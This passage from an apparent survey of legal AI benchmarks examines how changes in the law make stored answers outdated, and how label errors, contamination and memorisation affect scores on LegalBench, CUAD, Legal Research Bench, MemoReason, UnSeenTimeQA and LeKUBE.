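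The risk varies a lot by subject. Answers to questions on Roman legal history should stay correct, but answers on inheritance may not, because Switzerland reduced the share of an estate reserved for children on 1 January 2023. The test set of open questions includes 56 from the estate-planning course, and 49 of those come from exams before 2023, though not all 49 will depend on the reserved share.

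Three language models grade the open answers against the professor's own, and the lowest grade counts. The graders are instructed to penalize incorrect statutory citations, so a model that applied the 2023 inheritance rules to a 2019 exam could lose marks for using current law. The prompt, as Fan and colleagues describe it, gives the course title and standard advice for law students, but not the year of the exam. The dataset records the year, course and jurisdiction of each question, so anyone who knows of a reform can find the questions it might affect. Fan and colleagues suggest a mechanism to detect and update outdated answers, but leave it to future work.

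Benchmark builders can also filter out old answers. Büttner and Habernal (2024), in *Answering legal questions from laymen in German civil law system*, paired questions from the public with lawyers' answers and the statutory provisions behind them. Their dataset, GerLayQA, has 21,538 questions after what the survey *Natural Language Processing for the Legal Domain* (2024) describes as filtering for accuracy and relevance. Dropping every question whose statute has since been amended makes the remaining answers less likely to be outdated, but it also removes the only questions that could show whether a model's answers reflect a change. Such a filter also misses amendments made after it is applied. GerLayQA came out in 2024, so an answer that told tenants to object in writing under Section 574b would have passed the filter and become outdated in January 2025.

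### Eviction law on a single day

Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025), in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, turned a database of US eviction law into 6,853 yes-or-no questions with the relevant statutes attached. One is whether a landlord can evict a tenant for failing to dispose of waste. The answers are based on the law in effect on 1 January 2021, the date the database covers according to LawAtlas' *State/Territory Eviction Laws*, but none of the sample questions in the paper includes a date.

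The statutes come from the 2021 collection on the website Justia, or from the most recent edition available if a state's 2021 edition was missing. If a legislature amended a provision later that year, the new text could be paired with an answer based on the old one. Otherwise the questions, statutes and answers match well enough for testing search within the collection. They are much less suitable for testing live web search, because a system that finds this year's eviction law may be marked wrong.

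Even without the problem of dates, the right statute was hard to find. Zheng and colleagues limited each search to the law of the right state. A keyword search put at least one relevant statute in the top ten for 41% of the questions, and a meaning-based search did so for 51%. The questions share few words with the statutes that answer them. Expanding the query with GPT-3.5's reasoning about which legal rules might apply improved the keyword search by 10 points and the meaning-based search by 2.

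GPT-4o-mini answered 71.7% of the housing questions correctly with the retrieved statutes, 23.5 points more than without them. But it reached 68.5% when the added text was only GPT-3.5's reasoning, with no statute, so about 20 of the 23.5 points didn't require looking up the law. The closed-book score of 48% is roughly what guessing would give, so prompting the model to reason may have mattered more than giving it the statutes.

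A second set, Bar Exam QA, consists of multiple-choice questions from past US bar exams and a 2013 workbook. The keyword search found the right passage in the top ten only 5% of the time, and even with the right passage, GPT-4o-mini struggled to apply it. Court rulings, as well as amendments, can make the answers outdated. For example, the answers to questions that depend on the abandoned "undue burden" standard for abortion are no longer current.

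### Repealed provisions in Chinese law

*CLaw* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) avoids stale answers by naming a version of the statute in the question. In one prompt, the model must give the text of Article 1 of the law on ecological protection of the Qinghai-Tibet Plateau "dated 2023-04-26". Its collection covers all 306 Chinese national statutes in 424 versions, split into 64,849 entries.

Ten models from early 2025 or before had to recite provisions from memory or identify a provision from its text. The best, Doubao-1.5-Pro, gave the right article number 58.8% of the time. On average, accuracy at the level of paragraphs within an article was about a third as high. Xu and colleagues report that OpenAI's models often cited repealed or invented provisions, and they list text from the wrong version, often an older one, among DeepSeek-R1's errors. They don't separate repealed from invented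 provisions or count the wrong-version errors, so it isn't clear how many errors come from outdated knowledge. The collection includes the old versions, so comparing the wrong answers with them could show how many.

The collection is less suited to measuring change than its size suggests. It contains 424 versions of 306 statutes, so at most 118 statutes can have more than one version. At least 188 therefore have no older text in the collection that a model could confuse with the current one.

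Xu and colleagues also tested legal reasoning on cases that China's Supreme People's Court publishes as guidance for other courts. They started with all 256 cases available in April 2025 and removed two that were no longer effective. Few benchmark makers get such clear notice that an answer is out of date, because courts and legislatures don't normally identify the benchmark questions affected when they change the law.

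### What the remedies cost

When the date is known, the easiest fix is to add it to every question. The words "as of 1 January 2021" would be enough for all 6,853 housing questions. LEXam's exam years are less precise, so a lawyer would have to check any question on law that changed during the year. But dated questions still expire, and the date changes what they test. A model that knows only today's eviction law may fail a question about 2021, and a correct answer doesn't show that the model knows today's law.

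If the questions are meant to be about current law, somebody has to review the answers. Scheduled review dates like FreshQA's are little help with statutes, and regularly checking every answer takes a lot of time. At ten minutes per question, one review of the housing set would take more than 1,100 hours.

Automated search could reduce that work, but it also flags many correct answers as stale. Suppose 50 of 1,000 stored answers are stale, and the search gets one answer in ten wrong, as in Jiang and colleagues' sample. It would flag nearly all of the 50, along with about 95 answers that are still right. A person would then have to check about 145 questions instead of 1,000. Without this check, letting the program replace the answers would introduce more errors than it removed. Jiang and colleagues say they built their search to study stale answers, not for routine updates.

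For statutes, a more reliable trigger for rechecking an answer is a change in the text of the provision attached to the question. A program can compare the 2021 text with the current one and send only the changed provisions to a lawyer. This would miss court rulings. It would also miss many new duties. The answer to "does the law require landlords to do this?" may be "no" only because no such provision existed, and a new provision elsewhere in the code can change the answer to "yes". Zheng and colleagues released another 9,297 housing questions for which they couldn't identify a supporting statute, so those questions have no text to monitor.

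Benchmark maintainers should publish corrections in numbered releases, as AusClinBench does, although this means rerunning models on the changed questions. The harder problem is that old copies stay in use. For example, the historical bar exam questions in Zheng and colleagues' set also appear in training material for MMLU, a widely used general benchmark, and correcting one copy doesn't correct the other. Natural Questions and TruthfulQA each had more than 1,000 citations in 2024, although nobody has systematically updated their answers.

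Removing an outdated question takes less work than correcting it, but somebody still has to notice that it is outdated. Each removal also makes the test smaller and increases the share of questions about rules that rarely change, on which an outdated model does as well as a current one. It would be better to take the question out of the main score and keep it in a separate file with both answers and their dates. The email question would then have the answer "no" for 2024 and "yes" for 2025, and would test whether a model knows that the law changed.

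## LegalBench: 162 tasks of legal reasoning

Changes in the law affect a benchmark less if it gives the model the text it must reason about. An amendment to the law rarely changes what the words of a contract clause mean, so the stored answer usually stays correct. LegalBench, a collection of mostly American legal tasks, usually provides the text, but some of its questions include no legal text and can only test memory.

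Guha, Ho and colleagues (2022) published 44 starter tasks for *LegalBench* and asked lawyers and computer scientists to contribute more. A year later, Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023) released *LegalBench* with 162 tasks from 36 data sources. The 40 co-authors include law professors, practising lawyers and computer scientists. They wrote some tasks for the project and adapted others from published datasets, such as the contract dataset CUAD. Still others came from legal scholars who had labelled documents for their own research but never released the results.

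Four of the six categories follow a scheme that American lawyers call IRAC: spot the issue, recall the rule, apply it to the facts and reach a conclusion. Guha and colleagues added interpretation and rhetorical understanding. The evaluation company Vals AI lists the same six on its leaderboard.

| Category | Tasks | What the model has to do | GPT-4's score in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-spotting | 17 | Decide whether facts raise a given legal issue | 82.9% |
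| Rule-recall | 5 | State a rule or where to find it | 59.2% |
| Rule-conclusion | 12 | Give the outcome under a rule | 89.9% |
| Rule-application | The same 12 | Explain the outcome without errors | 82.2% |
| Interpretation | 118 | Answer a question about a legal text | 75.2% |
| Rhetorical understanding | 10 | Identify what a passage of legal argument does | 79.4% |

Interpretation makes up almost three quarters of the tasks. CUAD supplies 38 of them, and MAUD, a dataset of merger agreements, supplies 34.

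### Text, facts or neither

In one interpretation task, the model reads a clause from a confidentiality agreement and must decide whether the clause lets the recipient copy confidential information in some circumstances. The sample clause provides that any copies a party makes are also confidential. This implies that copying is allowed, so the answer is yes. The model can work this out from the clause alone.

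Other questions supply facts. In one, James, who is from South Dakota, sues Sophia, who is from Virginia, for $9,010,000 for negligence. The model must decide whether a federal court has diversity jurisdiction, which lets it hear disputes under state law between citizens of different states. Guha and colleagues tried a prompt that names diversity jurisdiction without explaining it, so the model had to remember the conditions and apply them.

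A rule-recall question may include no text or facts to work from. One example on Vals AI's *LegalBench* page is "Where in the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure are notice requirements described?", and the expected answer is Rule 4. A model that has never learned how those rules are organised can't work out the answer from the question. The other recall tasks cover citations, citizenship law in different countries and the ethical rules for judges in New York.

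"Reasoning over context" therefore fairly describes most of LegalBench but not rule-recall, which was GPT-4's weakest category in 2023. How much memory affects an overall score depends on whether the evaluator averages over tasks or over questions. Rule-recall makes up only 3% of the tasks but about 11% of the questions, because the citizenship task alone has 9,310 questions.

### A threshold that Congress can change

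Diversity jurisdiction requires that no plaintiff come from the same state as any defendant and that the amount at stake exceed $75,000. A plaintiff can add up claims against one defendant to reach that amount, but two plaintiffs can't combine theirs. Guha and colleagues wrote a program that fills in random names, claims and amounts, and used it to make six tasks of 306 questions each.

Congress sets the threshold by statute and raised it from $50,000 to $75,000 in 1996. In one sample question, two plaintiffs each claim $57,000 and $16,000 from the same defendant, and everyone is from a different state. Each plaintiff's total is $73,000, so the answer is no, but it would have been yes under the old threshold. In another, each plaintiff's total is $77,000, so the answer is yes, but it would become no if Congress raised the threshold to $100,000. That change would reverse two of the twelve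 sample questions in the paper. The other ten have much larger claims, already fall below the threshold or involve opponents from the same state.

How such a change affects the benchmark depends on the prompt. If the prompt states the $75,000 threshold, the stored answer still follows from the supplied text and remains correct as an exercise. If the prompt only names diversity jurisdiction, the question is closed-book, so the model has to remember the amount, and the old answer key would penalise a model that had learned the new one.

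Guha and colleagues compared the two kinds of prompt on GPT-3.5. Stating the rule clearly helped on four tasks, including two on diversity jurisdiction. On the others it made little difference or lowered the score. GPT-3.5 may already have learned some of the rules in training, or it may have been unable to apply them even when the prompt stated them. In the same study, models sometimes generated the claim that $50,000 is more than $75,000, an error that adding legal text would not fix.

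### Why the scores are so close together

On 13 October 2026, Vals AI's leaderboard listed 151 models. Claude Fable 5 was first with 88.56%, and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o had 82.21%. Nearly half of the models score between those two, a range of about 6 points. Some newer models score lower than their predecessors. GPT-5.2 has 82.8%, compared with 86.0% for GPT-5, and Grok 4.7 has 84.4%, compared with 86.3% for Grok 4.6. The progress looks larger when measured in errors, since Claude Fable 5 gets about a third fewer questions wrong than GPT-4o.

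Many LegalBench tasks probably have little room left for improvement. In 2023, GPT-4 scored above 95% on three of the issue-spotting tasks, and all three commercial models averaged at least 88% on the CUAD tasks. Some legal tests hardly need a language model. *There is no free benchmark*, by Guha, Zhang and colleagues, describes a company that advertised an accuracy above 94% on a test of whether one case explicitly overruled another. Simple programs that only look at which words occur get nearly everything right on that test. LegalBench has a similar task with 2,400 sentences from judicial opinions.

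*Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026), a study of benchmarks built from court records, found a related problem: the supplied text sometimes contains the label the model has to give. It recommends running a keyword search without any model, then hiding the label names and asking the model again. These checks would also show which LegalBench tasks require more than spotting a word.

The best score is 88.6% rather than 98%, so some tasks must still be hard or some answers in the answer key must be wrong. GPT-4 averaged only 47.8% on the 34 merger-agreement tasks in 2023. To use invented figures, a current model that scored 64% on those tasks and 95% on everything else would average about 88.5%. A group of difficult tasks could therefore hold down the average even if most of the benchmark no longer separates good models.

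The LegalBench paper's examples contain some likely errors. In one diversity jurisdiction question, Emma and Noah sue Elijah and Liam, but the facts list two states for Elijah and none for Liam. The stored answer is yes, which would be wrong if Liam were from Emma's home state of Kansas. The error could be in the printed example rather than in the dataset.

More generally, some clauses in the confidentiality tasks may be wrongly labelled "no". Guha and colleagues drew some of the "no" examples at random from excerpts that annotators had linked to other questions. One such excerpt, from a task about limits on use, forbids the recipient to copy information "save to the extent necessary for the Purpose". If it were used as a "no" example in the copying task, a model that correctly noticed the exception would be marked wrong. For a task on whether a sentence defines a term, a legal scholar checked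 the random excerpts and removed those that did. The paper mentions no such check for the confidentiality clauses.

The question about notice is unclear in another way. Vals AI acknowledges that Rules 4 and 5 both deal with notice and that the question doesn't specify notice of a lawsuit. A model that put Rule 5 first and mentioned Rule 4 for serving a summons still got no credit.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found all three kinds of problem in general benchmarks: labels that follow from how the test was built, source errors that later benchmarks copied, and questions with no single best answer. It gives no error rate for LegalBench. Lawyers could estimate one with fairly little work by reviewing the questions on which the top ten models all give the same answer and that answer differs from the key.

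**Contamination.** LegalBench has been public since 2023, and much of it was online before then. The paper's list of sources implies that 101 of the 162 tasks came from published datasets, 29 were already available on the web, and only 32 were new.

A contamination test exists for one of those published datasets. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, tested models on SARA, a set of tax cases behind two LegalBench tasks. They adapted a multiple-choice quiz that asks a model to recognise the original wording of a case. In the first round, four options are reworded copies and the fifth is "none of the above", so the choices reveal which positions the model prefers. In the second round, the original replaces one of the copies in a position that the model rarely picks. The contamination score is

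κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is how often the model picks the original and *p*ₑ is how often it chose that position in the first round. If a model chose the position 10% of the time before and 46% of the time with the original there, κ is 0.4.

Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that contamination partly inflates the models' performance. The quiz is only suggestive evidence, since a model may prefer the original simply because it reads more naturally than a machine-made rewording. Recognising a case also doesn't prove that the model remembers the answer. In their other test, which is closer to a real amendment, they changed amounts in the tax rules and the cases, then used a program to calculate the new answers. The model is given the new rules, but a memorised answer is no longer reliable. They report that language models working alone were less stable under these changes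 than systems that translate a case into formal logic and let a program apply the rules.

This evidence covers very little of LegalBench. If contamination added 20 points to both SARA tasks, the unweighted average across all 162 tasks would rise by only about 0.25 points. A public test also does not always inflate scores. According to *The Contamination Paradox*, how much a model memorises depends on its size and on how much memorising the test helps it during training. Earlier work cited in the paper found little or no effect under the training conditions common for leading models.

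A model can also benefit from knowing a rule well without having seen the question. *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember*, by Doyle and Tucker, compares rules that most US states follow, rules that few follow and invented rules. Models applied them to short cases about damages, hearsay and non-compete agreements, with 8 to 12 cases per subject. They did best with the common rules, worse with the invented ones and worst with the rare ones. Doyle and Tucker suggest that the common rule interferes when a model applies a rare rule that contradicts it.

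If they are right, a model's score on familiar American rules overstates how well it would apply a newly amended rule, even when it is given the text. Just after an amendment, most of what a model has read still describes the old rule, as with the German tenancy law.

Some of the differences between models may come from the prompt. Guha and colleagues tested five tasks with both technical and plain instructions, and the plain ones raised GPT-3.5's score by up to 21 points. The choice of worked examples also mattered. Current models are probably less sensitive to the prompt, but a gap of one or two points on the leaderboard is weak evidence that one model reasons better about law.

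The narrow spread seems most likely to come mainly from easy tasks, since several were nearly solved in 2023. Faulty answers probably also lower the top scores, though nobody has measured by how much. Contamination could have raised the scores of older and newer models alike, but the SARA test is too narrow to show how much it contributes to the narrow spread.

### Legal research with tools

Vals AI also runs *Legal Research Bench*, in which models have to find the law themselves. Its 413 questions cover eight areas of US federal and state law. Practising lawyers wrote them and reviewed each other's work. Vals AI bases its published scores on 208 questions that it keeps private, which makes contamination much less likely than with LegalBench.

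Each model works as an agent for up to three hours per question. It can use five tools to search the case-law database CourtListener, search the web, read web pages, find passages in documents it has already fetched, and submit its answer. In one public sample question, a haulage company wants to stop paying for leased refrigerated trailers that broke down. The manufacturer agreed to repair them under warranty but went bankrupt two months later. To answer well, the model must find the relevant Virginia statutes, work out that the contract is a "finance lease", and explain why the company must keep paying.

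In results dated 17 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 came first with 55.3%, ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 49.5%. These scores are not directly comparable with the nearly 90% on LegalBench, because an answer here counts as correct only if it contains every element on a lawyer's checklist, which has 9.35 items on average. With partial credit, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.6%.

The same model got 87.0% on LegalBench. Its research score is 32 points lower than that under strict grading and almost 4 points higher with partial credit, for the same research answers. LegalBench scores would also drop under strict grading. If a model answers 88.56% of questions correctly and its errors are independent, it has about a 30% chance (0.8856¹⁰) of getting ten in a row right.

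The tasks also differ. Most LegalBench tasks ask for a yes or no, which a model can guess, while the lawyers' reference answers for the research questions average 536 words. A model can find every relevant statute and still get the question wrong because it leaves out one exception. The grader, GPT 5.4, can also make mistakes, although it agreed with the majority of three human experts 87.4% of the time, slightly more often than individual experts did. So the gap between the two benchmarks doesn't show how much retrieval lowers scores.

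LegalBench is nevertheless a poor guide to how well a model does legal research. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 87.4% on LegalBench, slightly more than Claude Opus 5. But on the research questions about criminal law, Gemini got 19% right and Claude got 44%. On health law, Gemini got 33% and Claude got 77%. Both models had the same tools and grading, so these differences come from how they searched, read and wrote, or from what they already knew.

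Vals AI also labels questions whose answer depends on whether a rule is still good law or how it has changed. Across all models, 27.3% of the answers to these questions were fully correct, compared with 28.4% overall. Vals AI concludes that deciding whether a rule still holds is not a major obstacle in itself, but this result probably rests on few questions. The scores published for individual models are all consistent with a set of 29 questions, which could easily be slightly easier or harder than the rest for other reasons. Questions that require combining several authorities, such as conflicting court decisions, were clearly harder, with 20.7% of answers fully correct.

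Measuring how much accuracy models lose by having to find the law themselves would require a gold-passage run, in which the same models answer the same questions with the relevant law supplied. Vals AI already has much of the material for this, because every question comes with the authoritative sources behind its reference answer, about six on average.

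## CUAD: finding clauses in contracts, and how far memory helps

The original Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (CUAD) gives the model a whole contract, sometimes more than a hundred pages long, and the model has to find the relevant clause. LegalBench's CUAD tasks give the model a single clause. In both cases, the answer is in the supplied text.

*CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) contains 510 commercial contracts of 25 types, collected from EDGAR, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's public database of company filings. It covers 41 categories of clause that lawyers look for. These include basic facts, such as the parties and the governing law; restrictions on a business, such as exclusivity; and terms that could cost a party money, such as a minimum order.

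Law students labelled the contracts after 70 to 100 hours of training, and experienced lawyers reviewed their work. The team also used contract-review software to look for missed clauses, and stopped when nearly all of the software's extra suggestions were wrong. This process produced 13,101 labelled clauses.

For each category, the model marks the start and end of every relevant passage, or marks nothing. A marked passage counts as a match if at least half of the different words across it and the labelled passage appear in both. On average, the labelled text for one category takes up only 0.25% of a contract.

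### Precision at 80% recall

Recall is the share of relevant passages that the model finds, and precision is the share of its marked passages that are relevant. The model gives each passage a confidence score and marks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall, but usually marks more irrelevant text too. Precision at 80% recall is the precision when the threshold is set so that the model finds 80% of the relevant passages.

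Suppose a set of contracts contains ten non-compete clauses, and a reviewer lowers the model's threshold until it finds eight of them (80% recall). If it has also marked ten irrelevant passages, its precision is 8 / (8 + 10), or 44%. DeBERTa-xlarge, the best model of 2021, had this score. BERT-base, from 2018, scored 8.2%, which means about 90 irrelevant passages for the same eight clauses. At 90% recall, DeBERTa's precision fell to 17.8%, so finding a ninth clause would have meant reading about 42 irrelevant passages instead of ten.

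This measure sets the threshold using the test results, but a law firm has to choose one beforehand. Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, used 62 other contracts to set thresholds for an older RoBERTa model, aiming for 90% recall. On the test contracts, the model found 82% of the relevant passages with 8.2% precision. In 2021, a similar model had 31% precision at 80% recall. Much of the difference probably comes from Tekin's settings, which used the lowest available threshold in the 12 categories where the model could not reach 90% recall. In 45% of the cases where a contract lacked the clause in question, the model still marked some text.

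### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies give a general-purpose model the whole contract and score its answers differently, so their results aren't directly comparable with those from 2021. In *ContractEval*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on CUAD's test contracts. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 did best, with F1 scores of 0.644 and 0.641. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

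When a contract has a relevant clause, their scoring counts an answer as correct if it contains the whole labelled passage, however much else it contains. About 30% of the questions have such a clause, so a program that always returned the entire contract would have an F1 of about 0.46. Nine of the 15 open-weight entries scored lower. The study also reports how closely each answer overlaps with the label, and such a program would score poorly on that measure.

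*LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) tested four models on all 510 contracts. GPT-5.2 missed 11.6% of the clause types that were present and reported 11.8% of those that were absent. Gemini 3 Flash missed only 4.5% but reported 19.1% of the absent ones. The published rates imply that about 78% of the clause types GPT-5.2 reported were present.

The extracted text was often judged wrong even when the clause type was right. Another model compared each extract with the label and found a contradiction in 51% to 57% of cases. However, nobody checked this judge against human experts, and it was instructed to reject any extract that left out an exception or condition. Most of the contradictions were classified as errors of scope, so some may be disagreements about where a clause ends.

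It is also unclear how well a perfect reader would score on CUAD. COHUBICOL's *Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (CUAD)* notes that the dataset has no error rate for experienced lawyers. *LexGLUE* (2021), another legal benchmark, left CUAD out, partly over concerns that its annotations needed further review.

### What a contract says and whether it is enforceable

CUAD's non-compete question is whether a contract restricts a party's ability to compete. The answer is yes for a contract with this invented clause: "For two years after this agreement ends, the Distributor shall not sell competing products in the Territory." If the state whose law governs the contract banned such clauses in 2027, that label would still be correct because the contract would still contain the clause.

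Whether the supplier can enforce the clause is a different question. If the parties signed in 2018 and the dispute arises in 2028, the answer depends on whether the ban covers older contracts. The model would need the ban, its effective date and any transitional rule, none of which are in the contract. Because the answer depends on the law as of a particular date, the question's stored answer can become outdated.

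Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar distinction between finding clauses and "counseling", or advising a client on the risks. CUAD covers only finding clauses. Even if the parties later amended the contract, the label would still be correct, because it describes the document as filed.

### Public contracts and public labels

CUAD's answers don't go out of date, but a model may have trained on them. The contracts were already public on EDGAR, and since 2021 anyone has been able to download them with the labels. *LawInstruct* (2024), a collection of legal training data, includes two tasks made from CUAD and lists them as tasks to hold out when testing on LegalBench. Models can memorise labelled data. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) shows ChatGPT reproducing the first lines of CoNLL-2003, a labelled set of news text that people had uploaded to GitHub several times.

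Seeing the labels probably helps a model more than seeing the contracts alone. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave RoBERTa-base extra training on 8 gigabytes of unlabelled EDGAR contracts, its precision at 80% recall rose only from 31.1% to 34.1%. Average precision over all levels of recall rose by 2.6 points with the unlabelled contracts, and by 15 points with a tenfold increase in labelled contracts. Today's much larger models may gain more from unlabelled text.

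*Gaperon* (2025) reports that deliberately adding whole test sets late in a model's training substantially affected its scores. The paper considers such heavy leakage unlikely in ordinary training data. There seems to be no comparable figure for CUAD, though the recognition quiz that Kordjamshidi and colleagues used on tax cases could provide some evidence.

A model can also know a clause without having seen CUAD, because lawyers reuse standard wording. *MExAS* (2026), a benchmark for exhaustive search, merged 2,057 CUAD clauses that had identical text. Many of these may just be dates or party names, but some test clauses have probably appeared word for word in other contracts.

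### LegalBench-RAG: search without a test of currency

*LegalBench-RAG* (Pipitone and Houir Alami, 2024) turns CUAD and three similar datasets into a search test. The collection has 714 documents with almost 80 million characters, and CUAD supplies 4,042 of the roughly 6,900 queries. Each query names a document and poses a question about it, such as whether the promotion agreement between Exact Sciences and Pfizer includes a right of first refusal. The stored answer is a file name and the exact character range of the clause.

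A model could guess a "yes" answer from memory, but it could hardly guess the exact characters of the relevant clause. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) used the benchmark for this reason.

Pipitone and Houir Alami compared four search set-ups on a sample of 776 queries. At best, the top 64 passages covered 76% of the relevant text for CUAD and 31% for merger agreements. The paper's text and tables are inconsistent about which set-up was best, so these figures are only a rough guide to how hard the search is.

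A good score doesn't show that a system can find current law. The collection has no superseded versions, and each query names the document it is about, so a system that ignored dates could still get full marks. To test whether a system uses dates, researchers could add amended versions of some contracts and ask questions such as what notice period applied in March 2020. The system would then have to choose between near-identical texts, as in the French tax benchmark.

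### MemoReason: the same text with invented names

Memory may affect a model's answers even when the contract text is supplied. Yadav and Gurugubelli suspect that models fill in typical figures, such as a liability cap of $5 million, because those figures are so common in their training data. They didn't test this separately. A test could change the caps in the contracts and count how often the models still gave a typical figure.

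In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) did something similar with Wikipedia. They took the introductions of 100 articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and prepared 12 questions for each. Then they made ten versions of every text with invented people, places, dates and numbers. Rules kept each version coherent. For example, if a text mentions fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must also add up. An AI model drafted the questions and rules, and human reviewers changed almost half of the question–answer pairs.

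The table shows accuracy over all questions for six of the nine models.

| Model | Real content | Invented content | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | 3.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8% | 88.8% | 3.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | 1.4 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 87.3% | 85.9% | 1.3 |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 15.7%, comes from one small model on one type of question. The overall gaps are much smaller, but they matter for a strong model such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which made 1.8 times as many errors on invented content as on real content.

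The gap was larger on questions that require reasoning and whose answers change with the names and numbers, where all nine models lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points. Only three models did significantly worse on questions whose answers stay the same, even though these use the same altered texts. If invented names only made the texts harder to read, scores should have dropped on both groups. This suggests that familiarity with the facts is part of the explanation, although the two groups of questions may also differ in other ways.

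When models got a reasoning question wrong on an invented text, they gave the real-world answer only 1% to 3% of the time. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that models rarely skip the text and recite a stored answer, which seems right for the invented texts. With a real text, though, recall and reading lead to the same answer, so a model could use its memory without anyone noticing.

They also tried replacing only some of the names and numbers. Accuracy fell as the replaced share approached half, then partly recovered when every name and number was invented. A text that mostly matches what the model learned but contradicts it in places seems to be harder than one that is wholly unfamiliar. An amended statute is this kind of text, because it matches the version the model learned except for one phrase.

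CUAD may be less affected than these texts, since few of its contracts are as well known as the Apollo programme. But its standard clauses are familiar, so an unusual exception in one of them could cause the same problem.

### UnSeenTimeQA: a world of parcels

In *UnSeenTimeQA*, Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues (2024) first tried altering real texts. They gave GPT-4 questions from three older datasets, such as which team a footballer played for in a given year. With the right article, it answered 54% to 80% correctly, depending on the type of question. After they replaced the answers and the main names with invented ones, it answered 32% to 46% correctly, about the same as with no article.

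This drop is many times larger than the one in MemoReason, perhaps partly because GPT-4 is an older model. The method was also cruder, because a program replaced only exact matches of a name. If it changes "Lionel Messi" but leaves "Messi" further down, the article may no longer answer the question. Uddin and colleagues checked some examples by hand and considered such cases negligible.

Their own benchmark contains no real-world facts. It describes parcels that travel by truck and aeroplane, and asks where a parcel is at a certain time. When the text gave the start and end of every step, GPT-4o answered 94% of the questions correctly. When it gave only how long each step took, and some steps overlapped, GPT-4o scored 43%. Three people averaged 84% on a small sample of those questions. These results are for 2024 models, and newer ones would probably do much better.

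Because a program writes the questions, researchers can make new ones at any time, and no model can have learned where parcel p2 was at 9:47 p.m. A developer could still train a model on thousands of similar puzzles. The benchmark also has no matching set of real events, so it measures reasoning about time without help from memory and can't show how much memory would have helped.

### LeKUBE: invented amendments to real law

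*LeKUBE* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to statutes. Annotators from Chinese law schools rewrote 180 articles of the Criminal Law and the Civil Code, changing, for example, a penalty or the conditions for an offence. For each article, they wrote a multiple-choice question about a case, with a correct answer that changes under the amendment. Another 60 articles stayed the same, to test whether an update damaged the model's existing knowledge.

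The models were small even for their time. The researchers first trained two of them on Chinese law to make sure they had learned the old version. The researchers then compared several ways of supplying the new law. The table shows accuracy on the 180 cases.

| Model | No update | Keyword search | Amended article supplied | Trained on the amendments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-13B | 42% | 45% | 64% | 44% |
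| ChatGLM3-6B | 42% | 41% | 49% | 40% |
| ChatLaw-13B | 27% | 23% | 45% | 0% |
| LegalAID-7B | 37% | 35% | 44% | 40% |

Giving the model the amended article raised scores by 7 to 22 points, but giving it keyword search results barely changed them. The search collection held the old and new versions of each article, clearly labelled, along with about 110,000 other documents. The search may have missed the right article, or the model may have followed the wrong one.

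Training on the amendments also did little to improve the models' results on the cases. Three of the models could then recite 77% to 94% of the new articles word for word, but, as with Vietnam's reform, they didn't apply what they had memorized. ChatLaw scored zero, probably because the training broke its ability to answer in the required form.

### What invented content gains and loses

Researchers who use an invented amendment don't have to estimate a training cutoff or leave a six-month margin. They can also change one detail and keep the rest of the text the same. But the amendment has to be new to the model. Wang and colleagues have published their amendments, so later models may have learned the invented law in training.

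The main drawback of invented law is that it can't test live web search. A search would find no published commentary on it and no old guides for landlords alongside the new text. Someone would also have to invent the advance press coverage, transitional rules and later court rulings that come with real reforms. A high score on invented law also doesn't show whether a model knows the law in force today.

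Invented amendments may work best when paired with real ones. Researchers could give a model the 2025 text of Section 574b and ask about the tenant's email, then give it an invented version that allows objections by telephone and ask about a tenant who called. Both objections are valid under the supplied text and invalid under the old rule. One pair would be weak evidence, since a telephone call may just seem less plausible. But if a model did better on the real amendments across a few dozen such pairs, the gap would give a rough estimate of how much memory contributes to its gold-passage score.
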